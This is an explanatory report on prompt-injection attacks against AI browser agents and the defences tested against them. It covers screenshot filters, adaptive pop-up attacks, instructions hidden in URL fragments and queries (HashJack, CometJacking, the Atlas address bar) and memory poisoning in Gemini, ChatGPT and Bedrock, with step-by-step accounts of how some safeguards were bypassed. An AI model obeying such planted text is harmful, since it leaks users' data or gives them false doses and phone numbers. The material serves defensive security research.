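In Cao and colleagues' tests, WARD caught more than 99% of attacks on websites it had not seen in training, and 100% on four benchmarks from outside its training data. When they ran it alongside two agents on VPI-Bench, no attack succeeded. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in an average of 34% of test cases against one agent and 77% against the other. On 802 ordinary web tasks, WARD raised a false alarm at 0.2–0.35% of steps, depending on the agent and the version. It took about 2.4 seconds per step, less than any of the agents took to choose an action, so running it in parallel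 added no delay.

The researchers also gave an attacker model up to ten attempts on each test case. It got past the larger version of WARD in 3.1% of cases and the smaller version in 5.6%. This attacker used the same method as the attacker in training, including a quality check that rejected planted text if it seemed nearly harmless, so WARD had little practice with attacks that look innocent. In a second test with a different attacker, about 3% of attacks succeeded, but that test covered text tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents.

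WARD missed, for example, a fake recommendation box on a classified-ads site. The user wanted ten used bicycles in Berlin for under €200, and the box offered ten invented listings in exactly the format requested. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter filter would catch more of these boxes but block more legitimate ones. They also warn that WARD may not detect pixel attacks such as WebInject.

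### DeAction: checking the action as well

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, check what the agent is about to do. Their system, DeAction, examines each proposed action before the harness carries it out. A quick check approves actions that the user's task clearly requires, such as opening an email program to send an email. For anything less obvious, a language model works through four questions:

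- Does the screenshot contain instructions that could redirect the agent?
- What does the proposed action do?
- What is likely to happen afterwards?
- Does the action serve the user's task?

If the action doesn't fit, DeAction sends the agent an explanation and has it propose another action, up to three times, so the agent can often finish the task. In the tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent corrected 78% of those.

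Ning and colleagues tested three agents on high-risk tasks with planted instructions. DeAction cut the share of test tasks on which the attack succeeded from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's agent, and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. The agents' completion rates on ordinary tasks changed by −2.2 to +4.7 percentage points. DeAction's checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step.

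These reductions are large, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions could get past both the quick check and the search for injections.

### AdaptiveVPI: nothing suspicious in the picture

Zhang and colleagues built the AdaptiveVPI benchmark to test such defences against an attacker who knows how they work. It has 360 attack pages based on ten real websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and the BBC. Each page shows a pop-up with one of three ordinary themes: human verification, signing in, or permission to use a feature. Clicking the pop-up's button starts a file download or opens a fake sign-in form or permission page, but the button's address is never visible in the screenshot.

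Half of the pages were for computer-use agents, which receive only a screenshot and click at screen coordinates. The other half were for browser-use agents, which also receive a list of the page's buttons, links and form fields.

The benchmark measures three levels of hijacking:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts with that page.
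- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types something into the sign-in form, or grants the permission.

The levels help show where an attack stopped. For example, when SnapGuard protected the computer-use agent from the original pages, the agent reached the landing page in 77% of the attacks that had one, but never interacted with it. SnapGuard was therefore intervening after the agent had clicked the pop-up.

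Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack unchanged. In the adaptive attack, a language model then revised the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and the defence's responses to earlier versions. The model had no access to the defence's parameters and could not change the destination or the user's task. The researchers ran each selected page three more times, which gave 540 runs for each combination of agent and defence.

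The table shows the share of runs that ended in compromise for some of the defences.

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed attack | Browser-use, adaptive attack | Computer-use, fixed attack | Computer-use, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, with a smaller checking model | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
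| Examples of safe behaviour in the agent's instructions | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 91.99% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87%. These averages are high mainly because the fixed attack, an innocent-looking notice, had already succeeded in at least 87% of runs against most defences. Adaptation mattered most against the few defences that had initially appeared to work.

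SnapGuard mostly reacted to how smooth a screenshot was. Nearly all its alarms came from its texture check, and the screenshots had plain borders that lowered their scores. With SnapGuard, browser-use agents were compromised only 15.9% of the time, but this rose to 80.6% once the attacker could adapt.

WARD was designed to read HTML as well as the screenshot, but it still failed, probably because its developers keep only the page's text and tag names when they prepare the HTML. That would remove the address behind the button, which was the only detail that revealed the attack.

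The DeAction result needs more caution because it may reflect the small checking model more than the method. Zhang and colleagues used a checker with 8 billion parameters, whereas Ning and colleagues had used GPT-5.1 Instant in their tests with live agents. Zhang and colleagues also ended each test at the first blocked action, so the agent never received DeAction's feedback. The smaller checker stopped some attacks but also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent and in 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent.

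The agents in the main tests also ran on an 8-billion-parameter open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Pages that had succeeded against it compromised two other open models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, in more than 80% of runs with each defence. Neither is close to the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which might be less likely to act on an unexpected pop-up. But the attacker also used Qwen3-VL-8B and had only ten rounds, so an attacker with a stronger model or more rounds might do more damage.

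The same defences did much better against VPI-Bench's older, explicit pop-ups. For the browser-use agent, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each cut the compromise rate from 35.1% to 0%. For the computer-use agent, the rate fell from 82.7% to 0% with WARD, 17.3% with SnapGuard and 32.7% with DeAction. The defences can therefore recognise an explicit command, though most miss a deceptive but ordinary request.

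### Retraining and the cost of false alarms

Zhang and colleagues retrained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages, which cut the compromise rate to 0% for both computer-use and browser-use agents. To test for false alarms, they then replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. The retrained filter flagged 38.9% of these harmless pop-ups for computer-use agents and 76.7% for browser-use agents, up from 1.1% for each before retraining. It also flagged 42–46% of harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, where the original filter had flagged none.

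The retrained filter had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general, since legitimate and malicious ones looked so similar. The 0% also applies to the original attack pages, which the filter had trained on. Zhang and colleagues report no new adaptive search against the retrained version, so the 0% may overstate how much retraining improved security.

Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when a filter makes many decisions. *WAInjectBench* gives an example in which a combination of text detectors wrongly flags 2.48% of harmless comments. The pages in that part of the benchmark contain 6.7 comments on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is:

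1 − (1 − 0.0248)^6.7 ≈ 15.5%

Filters trained on realistic pages can do better than the retrained WARD. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 pairs of pages, most of them built around injections that Perplexity's researchers and their collaborators had found on live websites. The two pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a filter can't succeed just by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. Their screenshot detector wrongly flagged 6.08% of harmless pages, and its overall score implies that it caught about 93% of attacks.

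Half of the pages in that test contained an attack, a much higher share than in normal browsing. If only one page in 1,000 contained an attack, then over 10,000 pages this detector would catch about 9 of the 10 attacks and raise about 600 false alarms. If each alarm interrupted the user, most people would soon learn to dismiss them.

Larger models show the same trade-off between catching attacks and wrongly flagging harmless pages. Chen and colleagues also asked general-purpose models to find injections in text versions of the pages. GPT-6 Astra scored highest. Judging by its reported accuracy, it caught 96–97% of attacks, but it wrongly flagged 14–15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4–5% of harmless pages but caught 77–80% of attacks.

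### What OCR filtering can and cannot do

In Du and colleagues' experiments with the texture check switched off, SnapGuard's OCR text check caught only 49% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless images. That is still useful for a check that relies on a simple list of phrases. Removing the step that inverts near-white pixels lowered the full system's detection rate from 66% to 57%.

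More sophisticated classifiers still missed most attacks. Du and colleagues extracted text from the same images with DeepSeek-OCR, a model built to read text in images, and passed it to five existing text detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 76–78% of the VPI-Bench images but only 29% of attacks overall. Extraction alone took an average of 79 seconds per image, too long for an agent that takes a screenshot at every step.

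Strong commercial models can still follow written instructions in images, so screenshots are worth checking for them. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added one line of text to an image and had a language model repeatedly revise the wording. The attack succeeded at least 47% of the time in making commercial models, including GPT-5.5, issue a harmful command to one of their tools.

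I think OCR filtering is a useful first check for legible commands, especially when it is as fast as SnapGuard's. It also lets a developer see which phrase caused an alarm. But a transcript with no suspicious text is weak evidence that a page is safe. The text may have been too faint for the OCR program, the attack may contain no text, or the words may be the same as those a legitimate site would display.

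To catch deceptive buttons, the harness can look up a button's destination in the page's code before clicking, which needs no OCR. Many honest sites send visitors to another company's page to sign in, so an unfamiliar address does not prove an attack. The browser still has to determine whether the user's task justifies going there and entering a password.

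## How did text after the # in a web address become a command, and does removing it help?

Some browsers gave their AI assistant the full address of the open page, including the part after the #, and the model followed instructions that an attacker had written there. Removing that part from the model's context blocks this attack and has little downside. Attackers can still use the rest of the address or the address bar itself, as two other disclosures from 2025 showed.

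The filters in the previous section would probably miss such an attack, because they inspect the page and the attacker never touches it.

### The parts of a web address

Here is a harmless address for a page about tea:

`https://library.example/guides/tea?lang=en#brewing-times`

| Part | In this address | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Tells the browser how to connect |
| Host | `library.example` | Names the site |
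| Path | `/guides/tea` | Identifies the page |
| Query | `lang=en` | Gives the site extra details, such as a language or search term |
| Fragment | `brewing-times` | Points to a place within the page |

To load the page, the browser connects to `library.example` and asks for `/guides/tea?lang=en`. It doesn't send the fragment because the site doesn't need it. Once the page arrives, the browser finds the element named `brewing-times` and scrolls to it. Code on the page can read the fragment too. In a web-standards discussion, van Kesteren described a proposal to make the fragment available to service workers, scripts that a site runs in the background. The browser still wouldn't send it to the server.

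The site's logs therefore record the path and query but not the fragment. According to F5, which sells web application firewalls, those firewalls and intrusion prevention systems also miss the fragment. Both inspect traffic for signs of attack, but the browser never sends the fragment.

The fragment is still visible elsewhere. If an attacker emails the link, the email contains the whole address, so a mail filter could inspect the fragment. The user could also read it in the address bar, although a long address may not fit.

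### HashJack: from a link to a reply

Simonovich (2025), in *HashJack*, a post for the security company Cato Networks, showed that attackers could use the fragment to control AI assistants in real browsers. The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker takes the address of a legitimate page and adds instructions after the #.
2. The attacker shares the link, for example by email, on social media or on another web page.
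3. The user opens the link. The site never receives the fragment, so it sends its normal page.
4. The user asks the browser's assistant a question. The browser adds the full address to the model's context.
5. The model follows the instructions in the fragment. It changes its answer or, if it can act in the browser, carries out an action.

Checking the site's name doesn't help a cautious user, because the name is correct. The site's own protections don't help either. A content security policy, for example, restricts what a site's pages may load, but here the page loads nothing unusual.

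Simonovich tested six kinds of instruction on Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome.

| Scenario | What the planted text asked for | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Callback phishing | Add a false support number and a chat link to answers about a bank | All three |
| Data theft | Send the user's account details to the attacker when the user asks about loans | Comet |
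| Misinformation | Present invented news about a company's shares | All three |
| Malware guidance | Tell the user to install a harmful program or weaken a device's security | All three |
| Medical harm | Give a false dose for a medicine | All three |
| Credential theft | Add a link to a fake sign-in page | All three |

The data-theft case was the most serious because the user didn't have to believe or click anything in the reply. When the user asked whether they qualified for a loan, Comet sent a background request to the attacker's web address. The planted text included an instruction to attach the user's name, account number, transaction history, email address and phone number. Copilot and Gemini made no such requests in the tests.

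Edge showed a confirmation dialog when the user clicked a link in Copilot's reply. Chrome often rewrote Gemini's links as Google searches, so clicking one didn't open the attacker's site. Both measures make a fake sign-in page harder to reach, but they don't protect against a false dose or phone number in the assistant's reply, which can cause harm without a click.

The same instructions failed against Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas. Simonovich told Help Net Security that they failed against Claude for Chrome because it has no direct access to the fragment (*New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*). He gave no reason for Atlas, so it is unclear whether the browser withheld the fragment or the model ignored it.

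The tests used demonstration pages and product versions from mid-2025, and Simonovich gives no success rates. He told Help Net Security that widespread exploitation was unlikely because the user has to open the link and then ask the assistant something.

Cato sells network security products and recommends them at the end of the post, but Simonovich himself says network tools can't see the fragment. The products might block a phishing site or malicious download that follows, but if the assistant gives the user a false medication dose, there is no suspicious traffic to block.

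### How the three companies responded

Cato reported the flaw to Perplexity on 30 July 2025. When Cato could not reach the company, it opened a case on 14 August through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles reports of security flaws. Bugcrowd closed the case five days later as "Not Applicable" because it could not identify a security impact. It reopened the case after Cato sent more scenarios, but nothing happened until 10 October, when Perplexity acknowledged mishandling the report and rated the flaw critical. Perplexity reported a fix on 27 October and completed it on 18 November.

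Microsoft acknowledged Cato's report on the day it arrived, 20 August, and confirmed the flaw on 12 September. On 27 October, it reported a fix and told Cato it had also dealt with similar variants. Help Net Security lists the corrected versions as Comet 142.0.7444.60 and Edge 142.0.3595.94.

Cato reported the flaw to Google's Chrome bug programme on 23 August, and an engineer reproduced it two days later. Google then accepted only a narrower, low-severity bug, in which Chrome sometimes failed to turn a link into a search. At Google's direction, Cato filed a second report with Google's product-abuse programme, which marked it "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" on 3 October. The issue was still unresolved when Simonovich published on 25 November, and Google does not appear to have announced a different decision since.

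Simonovich told Help Net Security that Google considers the effect social engineering, meaning that it deceives a person without breaking a security boundary. According to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025), Google gave the same reason for not fixing another flaw, which let attackers hide instructions for Gemini in emails and calendar invitations.

The argument has some merit when an assistant only writes text, because the user still has to call the number or follow the link. But people have less reason to doubt a phone number when their browser's assistant provides it beside their bank's real page. The argument fails for an assistant that can act without asking, as Comet did.

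### An earlier test with browser agents

Simonovich calls HashJack the first known indirect prompt injection that can turn any legitimate website against an AI browser assistant, but the underlying technique is older. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta published in April 2025, had already put instructions after the # to hijack browser agents. HashJack added demonstrations on widely used products, and its link could come from anywhere.

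In WASP, the attacker posts on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. In the post, the attacker tells the agent that the function it needs has moved and that it must click a link. The link leads to a real page on the same site, such as the user's account settings, and the link's fragment contains the harmful task.

The researchers put the instruction in the fragment because some agents keep no record of earlier steps. An agent built with the VisualWebArena framework receives only the current page, the current address and the user's request, so an instruction in a forum post is no longer in its context once the agent leaves the post. An instruction in the fragment stays in the context for as long as the agent remains at that address.

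In one attack, a user asked the agent to upvote a Reddit post. The agent clicked the planted link, which opened the account settings, then read the instruction in the web address and replaced the user's email address with the attacker's.

The team compared this method with instructions written entirely in the post. Each rate below is the share of 42 test scenarios in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

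| Model | Keeps earlier steps? | Instruction in the fragment | Instruction in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 4.8% | 0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | 9.5% | 23.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Yes | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Yes | 0% | 7.1% |

The fragment helped the attack only against the two agents that kept no record. Since 7.1% is three scenarios, the pattern could partly be chance, but it fits the researchers' reason for using the fragment. Evtimov and colleagues also suggest that the address bar may not have displayed the whole instruction to the Claude agents, which worked from screenshots.

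The fragment looked much more effective when the team counted every diversion from the user's task. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was diverted 81.0% of the time with the fragment and 26.2% without it. However, the post told the agent to click the link, so an agent could count as diverted before reading any of the fragment. The completion rates are better evidence of whether agents followed the hidden instructions.

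Fragments were less effective by both measures in a later test. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two kinds of attack with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 in longer browsing tasks. Attacks through the address hijacked the agent in 6–10% of cases, compared with 57–59% for plain text. This agent kept its history, so a plain-text instruction could stay in its context from page to page without a fragment. The user also told the agent to move only by clicking the page's navigation buttons and never to use URL hashes (fragments), which may have made it less likely to follow the planted links.

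Together, these studies suggest that models are not especially likely to follow an instruction because it is in the fragment. The fragment is useful to attackers mainly because the instruction can stay with an agent that forgets earlier steps, and because they can add it to a link without being able to post on the site.

### Three ways to sanitise a fragment

A browser can remove the fragment from the copy of the address that the model reads and still load the full address. This matters because some sites stop working without the fragment. Lauritz (2023) reported a bug in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, that dropped the fragment during certain redirects. Some sign-in systems use the fragment to pass sensitive information between sites, and Lauritz warned that the bug could at the very least break them.

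Pages use fragments in three main ways:

- **In-page navigation:** `#brewing-times` scrolls to a heading.
- **Application state:** `#/basket/delivery` might tell a shopping application which screen to display.
- **Text highlighting:** `#:~:text=four%20minutes` scrolls to the words "four minutes" and highlights them.

A browser can remove the fragment from the model's copy, keep it only in a form that the browser recognises, or keep it with a label saying that it is untrusted. Here is what each option does to the tea address:

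| Option | What the model reads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | `https://library.example/guides/tea?lang=en` | The model no longer knows which part of the page the link pointed to |
| Keep recognised forms | The full address, because the page has a heading named `brewing-times` | The browser may remove application state that it can't check |
| Label it | The full address, with a note that the fragment came from a link | An attacker's instruction reaches the model too |

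#### Remove the fragment

A user might open the tea address and ask, "How long does this part say to wait?" Without the fragment, the model may not be able to identify which part the user means. The browser can solve this by sending the model the heading at the top of the screen or a screenshot.

Removing the fragment is harder when it stores application state. If a shop uses `#/basket/delivery` for one screen and `#/basket/payment` for the next, both screens have the same address in the model's copy. An agent that checks the address to see whether its last click worked might click again. It would have to check the page instead, which is usually possible.

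Highlighting would still work for the user, because the browser loads the full address. Removing the fragment from the loaded address would be more annoying. Bradley (2023), in *Scroll to Text Fragment*, reported a similar problem on a mailing list for browser developers. A highlighting link in a Gmail draft opened the right page but didn't scroll to the passage. The way Gmail opened the link caused the problem, but users would see the same result if a browser stripped the fragment.

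Removing the text after the # doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, because the model never receives that text. But the browser has to remove every copy. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found that Browser Use gives the model information about open tabs as well as the current address. If the tab information includes full addresses, removing the text from only the current address would leave the attacker's instructions in the model's context.

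Links on the page can also contain fragments, as WASP's planted links did. The browser can remove the fragment from the link it gives the model and keep the full link for when the agent clicks. A screenshot that includes the address bar is harder to clean, because the browser would need to crop or cover that part. Some pages display text from their own fragments, and a browser that cleans only addresses would miss it.

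#### Keep only recognised forms

A stricter browser could keep a fragment only if it matches something already on the page. In the tea address, `brewing-times` passes because the page contains an element with that name. A highlighting link passes if the quoted words appear in the page's text. An attacker's instruction that appears only in the link matches nothing, so the browser removes it.

This check keeps more information than removing the fragment entirely, and it gives an attacker little new opportunity. To make a harmful fragment match, the attacker would have to put the same words on the page, where the model could read them anyway.

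The check doesn't work for application state, because only the application can determine whether `#/basket/delivery` is valid. Accepting any short fragment that looks like a label or a path would be a weak test, because WASP's instructions were words joined by hyphens, and many sites name their headings the same way. A length limit would block long instructions but could still allow a short command. It would be better for the browser to remove any fragment it can't match to the page.

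#### Label the fragment as untrusted

A label interferes least with the agent's work because it leaves the address intact, but it helps only to the extent that the model follows it.

WASP gives some idea of how well this works, although it tested warnings about web content in general. When the agent read only the page's text, GPT-4o was diverted in 32.1% of cases without a warning in its standing instructions and 16.7% with one. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the share fell only from 53.6% to 50.0%. WASP also tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to give tool output the least authority. Even with the page in tool output, o1 was diverted in 58.3–85.7% of cases, depending on where the developer's instructions were placed. These models are now old, and current ones may respond better to labels.

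Labels are more useful when ordinary software enforces them. In SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues combine labels with fixed rules about what the model may read and which tools it may use. A browser could likewise block sensitive actions triggered by text from a web address, regardless of the model's output.

#### What the evidence can't yet show

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of removing URL fragments. Such a study would give the same agent the same links with and without the fragment, then measure successful attacks and failed user tasks. WASP and WebTrap compare two places to put an instruction, but neither tests removing the fragment.

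Claude for Chrome's resistance to HashJack is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that removing the fragment helps, because the product differs from the others in more than its access to the fragment. The fixes in Comet and Edge don't prove it either, because the published accounts don't explain how they work. They might remove the fragment, filter it or rely on a better-trained model.

Detection benchmarks don't fill the gap. Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe++ has a "URL segment" category with fewer than 0.5% of its attack pages, but every injection in the benchmark must appear in the page's HTML, Markdown version, accessibility tree and screenshot. A HashJack instruction exists only in the address, so a detector could score well on the benchmark without being tested on one.

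Removing the fragment by default seems sensible even without a controlled study. The browser can restore a fragment when it matches the page, and most users would probably notice no difference. The missing measurements matter more for estimating how often removal confuses agents in applications that store their state in the fragment.

### What removing the fragment leaves open

An attacker can put text in the path or query instead. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025), a paper on a tool for testing browser agents, lists both among the places where instructions can be planted. The site receives both, so its logs can record them, but many sites ignore query parameters they don't recognise and load the normal page.

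Removing the query from the model's copy of the address would lose more useful information than removing the fragment. The query may contain the user's search terms or identify the product on the page, and the agent may need to compare several such addresses. The page a link leads to can also contain instructions. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks that put instructions in a page's title, description and link text, which an address filter would not remove.

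#### CometJacking: the query became the user's request

LayerX, a browser-security company, found a more direct attack on Comet called CometJacking. Perplexity lets a link start a conversation with its assistant by including a question in the link's query string. This makes searches easy to share, but it also lets whoever writes the link choose what the assistant does.

In LayerX's attack, when the user clicked a link, Comet treated part of the link's query as a request. Another part made the assistant consult the user's stored information instead of searching the web. The request was to collect data from emails or calendar entries, encode it and send it to the attacker's server. Perplexity had checks to stop sensitive data from leaving, but they didn't detect the encoded data.

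LayerX demonstrated the attack on a connected email account and a calendar but gave no success rate. Unlike HashJack, the attack worked without the user asking the assistant a question after opening the link. The link made the assistant read from its memory, and the next section covers links that make an assistant write to it.

LayerX reported the flaw on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable", the same answer Bugcrowd had first given Cato. LayerX's post doesn't mention a fix.

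Removing the fragment would have made no difference, because the instructions were in the query. Cleaning the address in the model's context would not have been enough either, because Comet had already turned the query into a request. A safer design would put the question from the link in the assistant's text box and wait for the user to submit it. This would add one step to a shared search, but it would give the user a chance to notice a request to send their emails elsewhere.

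#### Atlas: a false address became a prompt

The third case didn't involve a valid address. ChatGPT Atlas has a single bar where users can enter either a web address or a request to ChatGPT, as SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* explains. Atlas therefore has to classify each entry as one or the other.

*OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025), a post for the AI-security company NeuralTrust, showed how an attacker could exploit the way Atlas decides whether text in its address bar is a web address or a request. The attacker writes a string that resembles a web address but contains an error and some instructions. When the string reaches the bar, Atlas rejects it as an address and treats all of it as a request from the user. In the demonstration, the instructions made the agent open NeuralTrust's website.

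That result was harmless, but it showed that the agent would act on the string. Jordà suggests that an attacker could place a false address behind a "Copy link" button and use it to open a fake Google page or delete files from the user's Google Drive. The post doesn't demonstrate either outcome. NeuralTrust found the flaw and published it on the same day, 24 October 2025. Its timeline lists no earlier report to OpenAI.

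The attack needs more help from the user than CometJacking does because the user has to copy the false address and paste it into the bar, as Futurism points out. But people often do this with real addresses, and they may not know what they have copied. A day before Jordà's post, Fortune (2025) reported that an Atlas user had demonstrated an attack in which a web page's buttons secretly copied text to the clipboard.

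Removing fragments can't help when the text in the address bar isn't a valid address, because the browser then has no fragment to remove. Labeling text by its source could make matters worse if the browser marks everything in the bar as the user's own words. Jordà recommends recording whether the user typed the text or the browser extracted it from an address. Pasted text needs its own category, since the user may have pasted it without writing or reading it.

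Jordà also recommends that a browser never automatically turn a failed address into a request to the agent. The user would have to choose between visiting a site and asking the agent, and would have to confirm before the agent used tools or acted across sites. Having to choose makes a combined address bar slightly less convenient, but a mistyped or malicious address would then produce an error message instead of a command.

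## How can a web page plant an instruction in an agent's memory?

Usually, the agent reads the page and saves some of the attacker's text along with the information the user wanted. A page can also use the user's signed-in session to send a forged request to the assistant's website, or display a link that opens the assistant with a prefilled request to remember something. In each case, the text enters persistent memory, and the agent treats it like any other saved memory in a later session. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

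Companies already use such links to promote themselves. The other methods are known mainly from researchers' demonstrations.

### The four stages of a memory attack

Persistent memory is usually just text in a file or database, and the harness adds some or all of it to the context in later sessions. An attack has four stages:

1. **Written:** the attacker's text becomes a memory entry.
2. **Kept:** the entry remains after the session ends.
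3. **Retrieved:** the entry enters the model's context in a later session.
4. **Acted on:** the model follows the entry, using whatever tools it has at the time.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent a question about a document from an outside source. The document also contains an unrelated rule about calendar events, which the agent saves to memory. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent recalls the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which reveals the user's private plans.

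*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways agents write to memory. An agent may save something because the text contains a command to remember it, or because the developer's standing instructions are to keep anything useful. It may also summarise a long or finished conversation and store the summary. Some agents save a completed task as a reusable procedure. Typically, nothing checks the text after the model decides to save it and before it is stored.

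Some browsers save information from web pages by design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* describes an optional feature, browser memories, that stores "facts and insights" from the user's browsing but not the full content of pages.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads its memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. A planted entry therefore has more chances to influence Hermes, because it is in the context even when it is unrelated to the user's request.

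### Why the user may not connect the harm to the page

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom states that ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact. When an airline cancels the user's flight a month later, the assistant recommends the company.

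By then, the user has probably forgotten the page, and the current conversation shows only their question and a confident answer. Someone who read the full record of that session would find the memory but not necessarily the page it came from. To trace it, they would need to know which earlier session created the entry and what the agent was reading at the time. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track this. Recording where each entry came from could help, although someone would still have to decide how far to trust it.

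The delay also makes attacks harder to detect in tests, because an agent that has saved a harmful instruction can look safe if the test ends with the first session. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that changed the agent gradually, or waited for a trigger, could get past checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

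### Gemini: a memory write that waited for the user's reply

In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got round a restriction on when Google's Gemini could save memories. As Rehberger explains in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Gemini generally did not use certain sensitive tools while it processed untrusted content. The restriction appeared to cover the memory tool, so a document with a simple command to remember something would probably have failed. Rehberger made the command wait:

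1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks Gemini to summarise it.
2. The document contains instructions for Gemini to put a conditional request in its summary. The request is to save certain facts about the user if the user replies with a common word such as "yes".
3. The summary ends with an offer to tell the user more about Einstein.
4. The user accepts, and Gemini saves the false facts.

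Gemini's memory then included the claims that Rehberger was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Rehberger asked Gemini how old he was to confirm that it used the planted information.

The control failed when Gemini saved the facts to memory. Gemini was responding to a real message from the user, so it treated the save as something the user wanted, even though the user had agreed only to hear more about Einstein.

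An attentive user could have noticed the attack. The conditional request was visible in the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it used the memory tool. However, these signs appeared only in the first conversation, so they would not help someone who received a strange answer weeks later.

Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the general technique. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low but did not rule out a fix. That rating seems reasonable for false trivia in a chatbot, since the user has to supply a suitable document and then reply. I think it would be too low for a browser agent, which could apply a planted rule to the user's emails or purchases.

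Techzine reports that Google and other developers had restricted memory writes after an earlier demonstration by Rehberger, in which ChatGPT saved similar false facts. The delay bypassed the new restriction. SafeBreach (2026), a security company, describes also using it to bypass Google's protections against an injection that immediately activates an unrelated agent. Rehberger recommends that Gemini ask the user before saving any memory and, once a conversation contains untrusted content, before using any other sensitive tool.

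#### From a blog comment to ChatGPT's memory

Rehberger used an uploaded document, but an attacker can do something similar with a comment on a web page. *HackedGPT*, a November 2025 post by the security company Tenable, describes how ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to open web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so a hostile page should have had little to steal or change.

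This separation limited what SearchGPT could read, but its output still went to ChatGPT, which could write to memory. Tenable got round the separation by planting instructions in the comments on a blog and asking ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed the instructions and included new ones in its output. ChatGPT read that output as part of its own conversation and updated its memory, which made it leak private information in every later response.

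Tenable gave OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* rates the flaw as medium and lists no fix. Its timeline ends on 16 March 2025 with the last of several unanswered requests for an update. Tenable's November post says OpenAI had fixed some of the seven problems Tenable reported, but doesn't say whether the memory flaw was one of them. The memory demonstration used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models.

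### Amazon Bedrock: a summary that kept the attacker's instructions

An agent can also save planted text without any reply from the user, as Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* showed in October 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for creating AI agents. The assistant was a chatbot that could read web pages and book, look up or cancel trips. It was not a full browser agent, but a browser agent's memory could work the same way.

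The attack went through all four stages:

- **Written:** the attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link to a page with hidden instructions. The assistant replied normally. When the session ended, Bedrock sent the conversation, including the page's text, to a model for summarising. The model copied the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented heading.
- **Kept:** Bedrock automatically stored every topic in the summary. Developers can keep such memories for up to 365 days.
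- **Retrieved:** the user returned several days later to book another trip, and Bedrock put the summary into the assistant's standing instructions.
- **Acted on:** the assistant booked the trip. It also used its web-reading tool to open an address on the attacker's server, with the booking details added to the address.

The user saw only a successful booking. The first conversation looked normal too, because the planted text targeted the summariser and did not affect the assistant's reply.

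When writing to memory, the summariser failed to separate the user's goals from the text of the page. The attacker had imitated the markers around the conversation, so some of the planted text looked like the developer's instructions to the summariser. Bedrock's default template also included an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation, which probably contributed to the failure.

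When Bedrock retrieved the memory, it made the problem worse by placing text from a stranger's web page in the standing instructions, which models usually give more authority than web content. Nothing then prevented the web-reading tool from contacting the attacker's server. Restricting the tool to a list of approved sites could have stopped the leak even with the harmful memory in place.

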